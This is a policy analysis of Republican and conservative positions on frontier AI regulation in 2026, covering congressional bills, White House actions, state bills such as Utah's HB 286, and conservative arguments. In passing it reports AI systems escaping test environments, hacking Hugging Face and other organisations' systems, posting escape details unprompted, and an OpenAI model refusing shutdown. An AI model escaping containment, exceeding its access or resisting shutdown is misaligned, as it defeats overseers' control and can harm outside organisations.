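The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 shifted the debate in Congress. OpenAI, whose escaped models included GPT-5.6 Sol, called the incident "unprecedented" (Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had left their test environments and reached other organizations' systems (Wheatley's *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*, 2026). In early August, Ted Lieu, the Democratic sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, said that such hacks were continuing and that Congress had to pass the bill that year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

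Cruz canceled a markup, the session at which a committee amends and votes on a bill, that he had scheduled before the August recess. He said he wanted to concentrate on child safety (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). His own CHATBOT Act, which would give parents control over their children's use of chatbots, passed the committee unanimously (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*). Brian Schatz of Hawaii, the act's Democratic coauthor, opposed Cruz on frontier models a few weeks after the recess.

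Then, in early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building AI sincerely believed "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI also went public with fears about their companies' products. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that the resignation had jolted lawmakers. Gold's sources thought only one bill had a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz was writing it with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, and John Thune of South Dakota, the Senate majority leader.

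### A duty of care and a power to block

The senators never published their text, although AI companies and advocacy groups saw enough of it to send comments. Its terms are known mainly from aides and a lobbyist who spoke to Reuters. According to Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, the draft had three main parts:

- Developers of the most advanced models would owe a "duty of care", which meant designing their products to prevent catastrophic risks.
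- The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.
- States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models, such as help with nuclear or biological weapons.

A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also gain the power to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions.

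As written, this was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, because a duty of care would apply to a company's precautions themselves, not just to whether the company had followed its own framework. If a laboratory found that its model could help someone make a virus, it couldn't defend releasing the model by pointing out that its own policy allowed the release.

The preemption clause, by contrast, might have removed the core of California's SB 53, since help with biological and nuclear weapons is among the main dangers that law covers. Whether the federal replacement would have been stronger depended on details the negotiators had not settled, including how much power the government would have and who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on tests. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was outside the talks but commented on the draft. She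 wanted the national laboratories to do the testing.

Cruz also described the bill's purpose narrowly, writing on X that it would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". The incidents that had pushed Congress to act involved AI agents that escaped their developers' control and broke into computers, not biological or nuclear threats. Nothing in Cruz's description shows that he meant to cover them.

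Even so, the draft is among the best evidence of a shift among senior Republicans. Thune decides what the Senate votes on, and Cruz had tried a year earlier to stop states from regulating AI at all. Neither is a populist or an ally of the safety groups. Thune's interest also predates the September panic. The new draft built on an AI accountability bill that he and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

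### Two weeks of pressure

Republican leaders outside the talks were much less interested. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, told CNN on September 13 that Congress should not "smother American innovation". Two days later he said AI companies "can self-regulate" and could slow down if they wanted to. A group of House Democrats asked him to delay a recess that would last until after the election so that members could pass AI safeguards first (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026)). He signaled that the House would not act on AI before the recess.

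Trump went further on September 14, when he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "strong and smart" president. For a Republican senator, supporting the bill now meant contradicting the president seven weeks before an election. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had cast the only vote for the moratorium in 2025, disputed the word "hoax". But he was retiring, and he still wanted the industry to write the first version of the rules, with Congress adding penalties and perhaps turning some of the rules into law.

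That week, Hawley went beyond his speeches about children and workers and pressed Republican leaders to schedule a vote on his testing bill. He and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that recent hacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about what agents could do, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Solender (2026) obtained the letter for *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley was milder with reporters, saying it was good that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".

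Outside groups added to the pressure on September 16 with the coalition letter that ARI published. Twenty organizations and five individuals addressed it to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. They wanted binding standards, independent audits, and evaluations before a company used a model internally. Such evaluations could have caught a danger like the one at OpenAI before it reached Hugging Face.

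The letter did little to show Thune that his own voters cared. The Institute for Family Studies was the only plainly conservative organization on the list, although Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI also signed. The only officeholder who signed was Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly. The letter's defense of state laws was another obstacle. Cruz considered limits on those laws essential to any deal, so a senator who accepted all of the letter's terms would have lost Cruz's support.

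Senate Republicans held their weekly policy lunch on the day Hawley's letter became public. Several of them said they did not discuss AI regulation in depth. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the party's second-ranking senator, said he didn't see a bill that was ready for a vote. Thune said of his own bill that he would see "if it gets any traction". Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) that passing a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms, and probably afterwards too.

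By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that he and the Democrats had no agreement and that he was "frustrated by that". Any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

The blame is hard to divide. Democrats had reasons to hold out, since Cantwell opposed overriding state laws in return for a weak federal standard, and some expected more power after the election. But Republicans controlled the calendar in both chambers. If Thune had treated the subject as an emergency, he could have brought Hawley's bill or his own draft to the floor and made Democrats vote for or against it.

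### Cruz's objection

The same day, Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia and vice chair of the Intelligence Committee, asked the Senate to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, which skips the roll call but fails if a single senator objects. Cruz objected, according to Belmore (2026) in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

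The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set binding technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have 30 days to report a safety or security incident, or 72 hours if it posed an imminent threat to national security.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives Cruz's reasons. He thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. He also described AI as a race with China, and said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". He said he shared the safety concerns and was still working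 on his own bill.

Warner answered that he had cut the bill down as far as possible, and that every senator he had spoken to in either party thought Congress needed to act. Schatz asked whether anyone trusted companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" (first sales of shares to the public) to put safety ahead of their share price. Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, said the bill could be one part of a broader plan to keep AI under human control.

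Cruz had a fair point about haste, because the bill did not yet have a number and senators normally use unanimous consent for measures that nobody opposes. Warner must have expected an objection, and one purpose of such a request is to make an opponent object in public. Cruz's complaint about secrecy is weaker, because his own draft was also unpublished, and the companies it would regulate had been allowed to comment on it.

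The dispute about judges is serious. A board that sets standards can act before anyone is hurt, but it can also become slow or too close to the industry. Cruz's draft would let companies go to court when the government blocked a model. Warner could have added court review to his bill, and Cruz could have accepted a regulator whose decisions companies could appeal. Preemption would have been harder to settle because Cruz needed it and many Democrats refused it.

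This was the second time that month that a Republican had stopped a frontier AI bill on the Senate floor, after Paul blocked Kennedy's. The objections don't show what other Republican senators thought, because staying silent during such a request is not a vote. But one Republican's objection was enough to stop even a bill with light requirements, and party leaders did not respond either time by scheduling a vote.

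### What the administration did without Congress

While Warner was speaking, Trump was having lunch at the White House with the heads of the leading technology companies, including Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Later that day the White House published a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump and the executives had signed. It made each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Johnson praised its "layers of internal and external review". When a reporter asked Trump why the public should trust these companies to regulate themselves, he said their leaders were "outstanding people".

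The accord had more content than that answer suggested. On December 3 the White House said Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, with minimum standards for internal controls due by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). A Republican White House got companies to promise the outside audits that California had dropped from SB 53. But a company that breaks the promise faces no fine, and the administration can end the arrangement at any time.

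The 30-day reviews under Trump's June 2 order were also voluntary, and the order expressly ruled out a licensing requirement. Warner's bill would have made a 45-day review compulsory.

Ten days after signing that order, the administration went much further and imposed export controls that kept Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market until July 1. Such controls normally restrict sales of sensitive technology to foreigners. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) listed the episode among the events that led to the kill-switch proposal. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing, despite the order's wording.

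Whether any of this counts as Republican support for frontier safeguards depends on what "safeguards" means. If it means action against dangerous models, the administration has done more than any state. California, for example, has never taken a model off the market. The withdrawal is also hard to reconcile with Trump's later "hoax" post, since officials don't normally force a company to pull its best product over a danger they think is imaginary.

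But a frontier-risk rule sets out in advance what all developers must do. The export controls applied to one company, which the administration had been fighting since February over military uses of its technology, so the motive could have been safety, foreign access, or punishment. Rival labs could not have learned from the case which capabilities would get their own models withdrawn. In September Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. He was arguing for leaving the decision to the president, which gives no protection if he or a later president decides not to use that power.

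The administration's record therefore makes it hard for critics to say that only Democrats think frontier models are dangerous, since a Republican Commerce Department has acted on the same belief. But they can still say that Republicans in power have rejected the binding rules that safety advocates want. Hawley's bill, a modest request for "a little more process", would put that informal testing into law, and the White House has shown no sign of wanting such a law.

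### Seven Republicans in a caucus of 26

The House gained a group devoted to the subject on November 19, after the election. Its AI Safety and Innovation Caucus has three chairs: George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican behind the Kill Switch Act. They plan to propose and endorse bills, and to bring in developers, independent experts and officials to brief members quickly after a serious incident. Whitesides cited catastrophic misuse and loss of control as reasons for founding it, which puts it in the frontier category. (An "Innovators Caucus" that two other members announced in September also wants a federal framework, but its main concern is small AI businesses.)

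Seven of the caucus's 26 members were Republicans, a number Wheatley called surprising given the White House's opposition to heavy regulation. That share is still low. Republicans held about half the seats in the House that month, so a proportional caucus would have had about 13. About 3 percent of House Republicans had joined, compared with 9 percent of House Democrats.

That ratio of about one to three is probably a better guide to the two parties' relative interest than the sponsor lists, because bipartisan bills usually recruit sponsors in pairs. It also reflects willingness to be publicly associated with the cause, which is not quite the same as interest. A Republican who joined the caucus in November was publicly taking up a subject the president had called a hoax two months earlier. On the other hand, joining doesn't commit a member to any particular rule, so someone who wants only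 voluntary standards could belong.

### The lame duck and the next Congress

Cruz had left open the possibility of a markup in the lame-duck session, and Schatz had wanted the Senate to focus on AI then. By December 5 there was no public sign of that markup or of a floor vote on any of these bills. All of them will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

Democratic control will change who decides what the House votes on. As speaker, Johnson could keep AI off the floor in September, but he will lose that power in the minority. Lieu has privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI to Democratic leaders. If those leaders bring something like the FRONTIER Act to a vote, every House Republican will have to take a position on the record, including the great majority who have so far neither sponsored a bill nor joined the caucus.

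However, the vote might reveal less than it seems to. Obernolte and Cruz both joined negotiations partly because they wanted one national standard in place of state laws. Democratic chairs could remove that part, and many Republicans would then vote no even if they did not object to audits or incident reports. A bill that kept some preemption of state laws would be a fairer test of what Republicans think about catastrophic risk. It would also have a better chance in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes.

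Getting Trump's signature would remain the largest obstacle. But a Republican sponsor could point him to one sentence in the accord he signed: "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

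## What have Republican state lawmakers done?

Republican state lawmakers have advanced frontier-risk rules further than Republicans in Congress have. Between June 2025 and February 2026, they introduced bills in at least four states: Michigan, Nebraska, Utah and Tennessee. All four bills got through a committee and one passed a chamber, but none has become law. The Utah bill drew the most attention because a Republican White House tried to stop it.

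### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia entered the Utah House in January 2025 after working as a sales manager at Google and the software company Workday. His first major law required social media companies to let users move their data to rival services, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A year later he introduced HB 286, the AI Transparency Act.

Much of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) follows SB 53. The version a House committee approved uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. It would require large developers to publish and follow a "public safety plan", Utah's name for the safety framework in SB 53, and to send regular reports on in-house use to a state AI office.

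Utah's version was tougher than California's in two ways. A repeat violation could have cost $3 million, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation. Developers would also have had to report a loss of control that showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI might have had to tell Utah about the models that escaped and hacked Hugging Face. But only large developers would have had to report incidents, while California requires reports from small ones too.

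The second part of Utah's HB 286 would also require a large developer to have a "child protection plan" if its chatbot had at least a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. The plan had to address chatbot behavior toward a minor that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress if a person did it. A developer with no public chatbot would need only the safety plan.

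Fiefia's inspiration for the bill was Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide, according to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026). Raine's death explains the child protection plan but not the clauses on biological weapons. In his launch statement, in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*, Fiefia mentioned "the most severe risks" from advanced AI and said AI experts and child safety groups had given extensive input. The experts probably supplied much of the half on frontier AI.

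### Trump's order and the one-sentence memo

Fiefia introduced his bill about a month after Trump's December 11, 2025, order against state AI laws. A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so this one set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones within 90 days. States on the list could lose federal broadband funds. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reported that Commerce missed the deadline, but that the threat to funding still led Virginia's lawmakers to hold back.

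The order named only Colorado and targeted laws already in force, so it did not apply to a pending bill in Utah. White House officials instead urged Fiefia directly to drop the bill, in several conversations over about two weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Axios' source said the officials offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable, and that one told him nothing Fiefia could do would satisfy the official.

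On February 12 the White House sent a one-sentence memo to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) says the administration is "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda", but gives no reasons. Michael McKell, the bill's Republican sponsor in the Senate, told reporters that the White House had national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked. Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies doubted that national security was the real motive, because Sacks had pushed to let Nvidia sell more chips to China.

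Officials refused to negotiate, even though Trump's order had exempted child-safety laws from the federal preemption it called for and they could have asked Fiefia to keep the child protection plan and delete the rest. An opinion article in Deseret News (2026) accused the White House of having "abruptly reneged on its compromise" with Republican states. Axios noted that HB 286 resembled California's SB 53 and that the two together could set a national standard in practice. A similar law in a Republican state would also have made it harder for Sacks to blame such laws on blue states, which may be why officials opposed the whole bill.

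### How the bill died

A Utah House committee voted 8 to 0 for HB 286 on January 27, with two members absent (Utah House of Representatives, 2026). On February 5 the full House "circled" the bill, Utah's term for putting it on hold. The House sent it back to the Rules Committee on March 3 and struck its enacting clause on March 6, the last day of the session. The action log in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), the source for these dates, shows that the bill never got a floor vote or left the House, although Broadband Breakfast wrote that it died in the Senate.

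Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, said the "mid-session attack memo" had caused enough confusion to doom the bill (Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026)). But the House had stopped work on the bill a week before the memo. The memo may have kept the bill from moving again. Private pressure from the White House seems to have begun around the time the House stopped work, though the log doesn't include a reason for the hold.

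Fiefia also had a separate child safety bill that dealt only with chatbots. The House passed it 68 to 1, but the Senate rejected it 12 to 15, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026).

### Michigan, Tennessee and Nebraska

Republican Sarah Lightner introduced the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) in June 2025, before Fiefia acted and three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Her bill covers companies that spend more than $100 million a year developing foundation models (large general-purpose models) and have spent $5 million on a single model. Gander Newsroom reported that these companies would have to test for dangerous capabilities and take reasonable safeguards against any risk of killing or seriously harming more than 100 people or causing more than $100 million in damage. The damage threshold is a tenth of California's.

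Lightner's bill also requires outside audits and protects whistleblowers. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) places it closer to the original, stricter version of New York's RAISE Act than to SB 53. A companion bill would create felonies for criminal uses of AI.

The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, predicted that the two bills would drive AI development out of the state, probably to Asia. That seems unlikely for the frontier bill, since the few companies that spend $100 million a year on frontier models are mostly in California. The House Judiciary Committee approved HB 4668 without changes in September 2025 (MichiganVotes' *2025 House Bill 4668* (2025)). In June 2026, however, CSIS judged it "not close to final approval".

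Tennessee's bill went furthest. Jason Zachary, the deputy speaker of the House, and Senator Ken Yager presented it as a way to protect children and families, but it would also have required large developers to disclose how they assess and reduce wider risks. Fifteen of its 16 sponsors were Republicans, and the House passed it on April 16, 2026, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). A bill needs 50 votes to pass the House and Democrats hold 24 seats, so at least 26 Republicans must have voted for it. The Senate version died eight days later, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

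The White House also influenced this bill. StateScoop (2026) reported that an analyst told a state advisory council the bill had become much narrower after a White House review. The Republican votes in the House are therefore weaker evidence, since members may have been approving a text that the administration had already changed to suit itself. But the review suggests that by April the White House was willing to negotiate over a Republican frontier bill, which it had refused to do in February.

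Most members of Nebraska's officially nonpartisan legislature are Republicans. One of them, Tanya Storer, wrote LB 1083, which would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and large chatbot providers to publish plans for managing risks to children. A committee advanced it 7 to 0 (Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026)), and Storer named it her priority bill. The legislature postponed it indefinitely on April 17 without a final vote, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). Storer and eight colleagues then proposed a study of what Nebraska should do about AI's risks to public safety.

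The Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska bills all paired a catastrophic-risk plan with a child protection plan, which suggests that their sponsors worked from a shared template. Andrew Doris, an analyst at the Secure AI Project, a safety group in Washington, testified for both the Michigan and Nebraska bills. Critics could fairly say that these Republicans had help from the national safety movement. But state legislators have small staffs and often take draft language from outside groups, and these sponsors chose to put their own time and reputations into the subject.

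### What other Republican states regulate

Most Republican state lawmakers have preferred narrower rules. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) found that they had mostly focused on deepfakes, biometric data and child safety. Texas's HB 149, passed in 2025, sounds like a broad AI law, but it mainly requires state agencies to disclose when residents are dealing with an AI, bans collecting biometric identifiers without consent, and restricts AI-made sexual images of children. Indiana limited the use of automated systems in handling health claims.

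Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who sponsored the Texas law, explained to Bloomberg Government why it stopped there. He said legislators can regulate "what AI could theoretically do" or ban "things that we absolutely do not want artificial intelligence to do", and that Texas had found the second approach more effective. Laws against known abuses are easier to write and enforce, but this approach can't address a catastrophe, which a state wants to prevent before the first case. Capriglione spoke in March 2026, before the Hugging Face hack made loss of control less theoretical.

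Florida Governor Ron DeSantis has opposed Trump on AI more openly than almost any other Republican in office. He backed an "AI Bill of Rights", and Florida lawmakers spent months on proposals he promoted to stop AI systems from using customers' names, images or likenesses without consent. A related House bill would have required parents' permission before minors could use certain chatbots. The state Senate passed the AI Bill of Rights in early March 2026, but Daniel Perez, the Republican speaker of the Florida House, refused to bring it to the floor and said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws.

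That June, DeSantis called federal preemption "bad policy" and "even worse politics", days after the attorney general he had picked sued OpenAI (Institute for Family Studies' *A GOP revolt over AI is taking shape* (2026)). He was defending consumers, children and Florida's right to make its own laws. The measures he backed would not require developers to check whether their models could help someone build a weapon, so his quarrel with Trump is weak evidence of support for frontier-risk rules.

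### Who signed the March letter

In early March 2026, as HB 286 was failing, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump. They said they were "deeply concerned" that officials were pressing lawmakers in Utah and elsewhere to abandon "legislation aimed at mitigating risks at leading AI labs" and protecting people, including the young. They argued that state action was "fully consistent with conservative principles". ARI helped coordinate the letter, and its spokesman, Chris MacKenzie, described "a real groundswell of support" among Republicans (Institute for Family Studies' *The White House's AI Strongarming Frustrates Fellow Republicans* (2026)). About one in 80 of the country's roughly 4,000 Republican state legislators signed.

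The phrase about leading AI labs makes the letter more relevant to frontier risk than the Republican governors' letter of June 2025, which did not mention catastrophe. But a legislator could sign it only to defend states' authority. Thad Claggett of Ohio signed it, and his own AI bill would ban any form of legal personhood for AI, a measure that places no safety duty on developers.

A legislator's own bills are a better guide to support for frontier AI safety rules than a signature on a letter. Fiefia, Lightner, Storer, Zachary and Yager all put their names to bills that impose duties aimed at preventing catastrophe. DeSantis and Claggett defended state power or other kinds of AI law. Fiefia also defended state power, and in June 2026 he was one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze on state laws in the draft Great American AI Act. He told Bloomberg Government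 that he supports a federal standard, but that "silencing states is not the answer".

Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, moved toward supporting frontier AI regulation in 2026. In February he defended the state against the White House, but his argument would have left frontier models alone. He said it was "one thing" for a company to develop a model to compete with China, and another to sell "sexualized chatbots to kids in my state". On September 14, after the summer's hacks, he asked Congress for a national framework for frontier AI with mandatory incident reports, protection for employees who raise concerns, and independent evaluations, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. The same day, Trump complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers.

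### What they risked

Axios reported in March that fear of angering the White House was holding back AI safety bills in several Republican states. A sponsor risked losing the bill, as Fiefia did, and perhaps the president's goodwill in the next primary. If a bill became law, the state risked being sued or losing its broadband money.

On June 23, 2026, he beat a sitting Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in the primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he had campaigned against money from AI super PACs and "tech oligarchs", and said he would keep working on AI in the Senate. The result shows that a Republican could defy the White House on frontier AI and still win easily among Republicans in Utah. It doesn't prove that voters rewarded him for HB 286, because many local matters can decide a state primary.

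No Republican-led state has enacted a frontier-risk rule. The American Enterprise Institute counts three states that have, all led by Democrats. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) adds a fourth Democratic-led state, Connecticut, where a broader AI law also regulates frontier developers.

But Republicans did vote for the strictest of those laws, Illinois's SB 315, which requires regular outside audits. It passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, MeriTalk reported. Democrats hold 78 House seats and 40 Senate seats, so at least 32 of the 40 House Republicans and 12 of the 19 Republican senators must have voted yes. Those votes were politically easier than sponsoring HB 286, because Democrats could have passed the bill alone. However, few Assembly Republicans in California had backed SB 1047, even though the Democratic majority there was just as secure.

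## What do conservative writers argue?

Votes and sponsorships show that some Republicans want frontier-risk rules, but not whether they want them for conservative reasons. Several writers on the right have argued for such rules on conservative grounds. Their arguments are relevant to the claim that AI safety ideas belong to the left, because a reader could accept most of the premises without sharing the views of Joe Biden or effective altruists.

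| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| National security | Government must defend the country. Hostile states and terrorists could use advanced AI to kill on a huge scale. | Developers should have to guard against that use. |
| Private power | Markets need rules to serve ordinary people. A few companies with their own politics control the most advanced models. | Those companies should not police themselves. |
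| Human dignity | God made people in his image, so nothing should supersede them. AI companies are trying to build machines that surpass people. | Politics should steer or stop that work. |
| Prudence | Nobody knows how dangerous future models will be. Some mistakes are permanent. | Developers should carry a high burden of proof, or at least show the government what they are doing. |

These conclusions are too general to be laws because they don't specify whether companies should publish information, hire outside auditors or wait for official permission. Most of these writers ask only for disclosure or propose no rule.

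### Hostile states and terrorists

In a 2025 Townhall piece, *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI*, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI made the national security argument. He began from the conservative goal of peace through strength and compared securing AI to Ronald Reagan's struggle against Soviet communism. He named today's adversaries as the Chinese Communist Party, rogue regimes and terrorist groups, and warned that they could use advanced AI to develop a new bioweapon that kills hundreds of millions of people, take over power and water systems, or cripple the country with cyberattacks.

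SB 53 and the federal bills name these harms, so this argument leads to a frontier-risk rule more directly than the others do. But Steinhauser didn't say which rule he wanted. He objected to AI development "without transparency or oversight" and called for "proper safeguards". He became specific only in May 2026, when he signed the Humans First letter asking for mandatory testing and government approval.

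He also overstated how many conservatives agreed with him. His list of people on the right who had "joined the fight for AI security and safety" included Ron Johnson and Ron DeSantis, who objected to federal preemption more out of concern for states' power than about catastrophe.

Steinhauser didn't discuss a limit of this argument. A rule for American developers can make it harder for a terrorist to get help from an American model, or for a Chinese spy to steal one, but it can't stop a Chinese laboratory from training its own. National security is therefore a strong reason to require protection against theft and misuse, but a much weaker reason to slow American companies down.

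### A few companies with too much power

Joel Thayer's *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (Washington Examiner, 2026) criticized the right's libertarian wing. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, argued that conservatives have long passed laws to protect the family, wages and national security when markets failed to. He warned that a handful of firms hold the best models, the biggest datasets and the computing power that a rival would need. These firms, he said, have political biases, can influence opinion on a large scale, and may face pressure from foreign governments to censor. He thought Congress had waited too long to regulate social media and would repeat the mistake with AI.

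Most of this has little to do with catastrophe. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers before an election would confirm Thayer's fears without endangering anyone's life. He gets closer to frontier risk when he explains why the companies' own controls don't reassure him. Anthropic's Mythos escaped from a sealed test environment and then posted details of its method on public websites, though no one had asked it to. In experiments by Palisade Research, an OpenAI model refused to shut down when told to.

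Thayer wants "clear rules around transparency, accountability, and fair access" but rejects "heavy-handed regulation". The transparency and accountability rules would fit a disclosure law like SB 53. Fair access could work against safety, because Anthropic limited the release of Mythos so that not everyone could use it.

Distrust of concentrated power also applies to governments. Steinhauser warned in Townhall that Big Tech and Big Government might use artificial general intelligence together to track people and silence dissent. A reader who shares that fear may support forcing companies to publish what they know but hesitate to let a federal office decide which models can exist.

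An essay from the conservative outlet Blaze Media starts from the same distrust and opposes the large laboratories' regulatory agenda. It describes Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as competing in a "race for regulatory capture", and favors open-source AI that no company or country controls. Its author hopes that neither the United States nor China decisively wins, and makes the same accusation as Sacks without sharing his loyalty to the administration. The essay shows that populist anger at the AI companies doesn't reliably produce support for regulating them.

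### People made in God's image

The religious argument starts from the belief that God made people in his image and gave them a special place on Earth, and that they "are not to be superseded by anything else", as Steinhauser told Woolf.

Brad Littlejohn of American Compass developed this argument in *The right's looming war over AI*, written for the Christian magazine WORLD after the National Conservatism Conference of September 2025. Rachel Bovard, who organized the conference, opened it by saying that "there is no such thing as a transhuman conservatism". Hawley said the transhumanist ideal "rejects the common man's worth". Geoffrey Miller, the psychologist who later signed the Humans First letter, called AI developers "betrayers of our species".

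Littlejohn, more careful than the speakers he quoted, pointed out that a person can denounce a company's business model or its founders' ideology without denouncing the technology. He wrote that people can still steer AI and should use politics to choose a direction and keep to it, but he proposed no rule for doing so.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies took his theory of how the steering might happen from Karl Polanyi, the economic historian who wrote *The Great Transformation* in 1944. Polanyi described a "double movement", in which market forces treat people as instruments and society then mobilizes to protect itself. Toscano wanted the Trump administration to bring both sides into government and give them a place to negotiate. This proposal covered who would be heard, and he supported duties only later, when he signed the Humans First letter and his institute endorsed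 mandatory audits.

Other Christians accept similar premises but ask for less. In May 2025 a group of ministers wrote to the White House that they did not want AI to slow down, only to see it "accelerating responsibly", Woolf reported. One of them, the pastor Jeff Grenell, worried mainly that AI would replace thinking. He tells trainee pastors that they may let it write an outline but not a manuscript.

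Several conservative institutions have discussed human dignity at length without reaching the question of frontier rules:

- Thayer returned to the subject in August 2026. Thayer (2026), in *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI*, described moral discernment as "an affirmative duty of the builder", which is a moral standard that no regulator could enforce as it stands.
- The American Enterprise Institute convened a Council on AI Ethics made up mostly of social conservatives. According to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*, its founding document begins by setting "practical issues" aside.
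- Oren Cass, who founded American Compass, debated the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone with two of its best-known proponents, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in American Compass' *Is AI Really Going to Kill Us All?*.

*Beyond Safetyism*, a 2025 essay in the conservative journal *American Affairs*, gives the most candid explanation of why social conservatives often stop short of backing frontier AI safety regulation. It proposes requiring a parent's consent before minors can use AI chatbots, and admits that this would do nothing about models that run amok or help someone release a biological weapon. Without dismissing those dangers, it argues that warnings of extinction reminded conservatives of climate activism and the pandemic, and that voters rarely act on threats unlike anything they have experienced. It concludes that lawmakers should begin with harms people can already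 see.

That was a reasonable political judgment in August 2025, but within a year Republicans in Congress were citing AI systems that had escaped their developers' control, so the danger was no longer entirely outside voters' experience.

Of the four arguments, the one from human dignity draws least on the AI safety movement, so it is the best evidence that some conservatives came to worry about AI independently. It is also the hardest to turn into a rule about frontier risk. If building a machine that surpasses human beings is wrong in itself, the natural remedy is a ban, because a company could follow every requirement in SB 53 and still build the machine these writers object to.

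### Permanent mistakes

Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argued from uncertainty in *Ninety-five theses on AI*. He wrote it while Biden's executive order on AI was in force. The order made companies report on their largest training runs under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. Hammond thought this use of the law was appropriate given the national security risks of advanced AI, though many Republicans saw it as an abuse.

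Hammond also defended the computing threshold against an argument conservatives often make, that government should regulate how people use AI and not the technology itself. He replied that this approach only sounds friendlier to markets, because rules based on use tend to spread across the whole economy, and he gave the European Union's AI Act as an example. Training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, but a threshold based on it is simple and applies to few companies.

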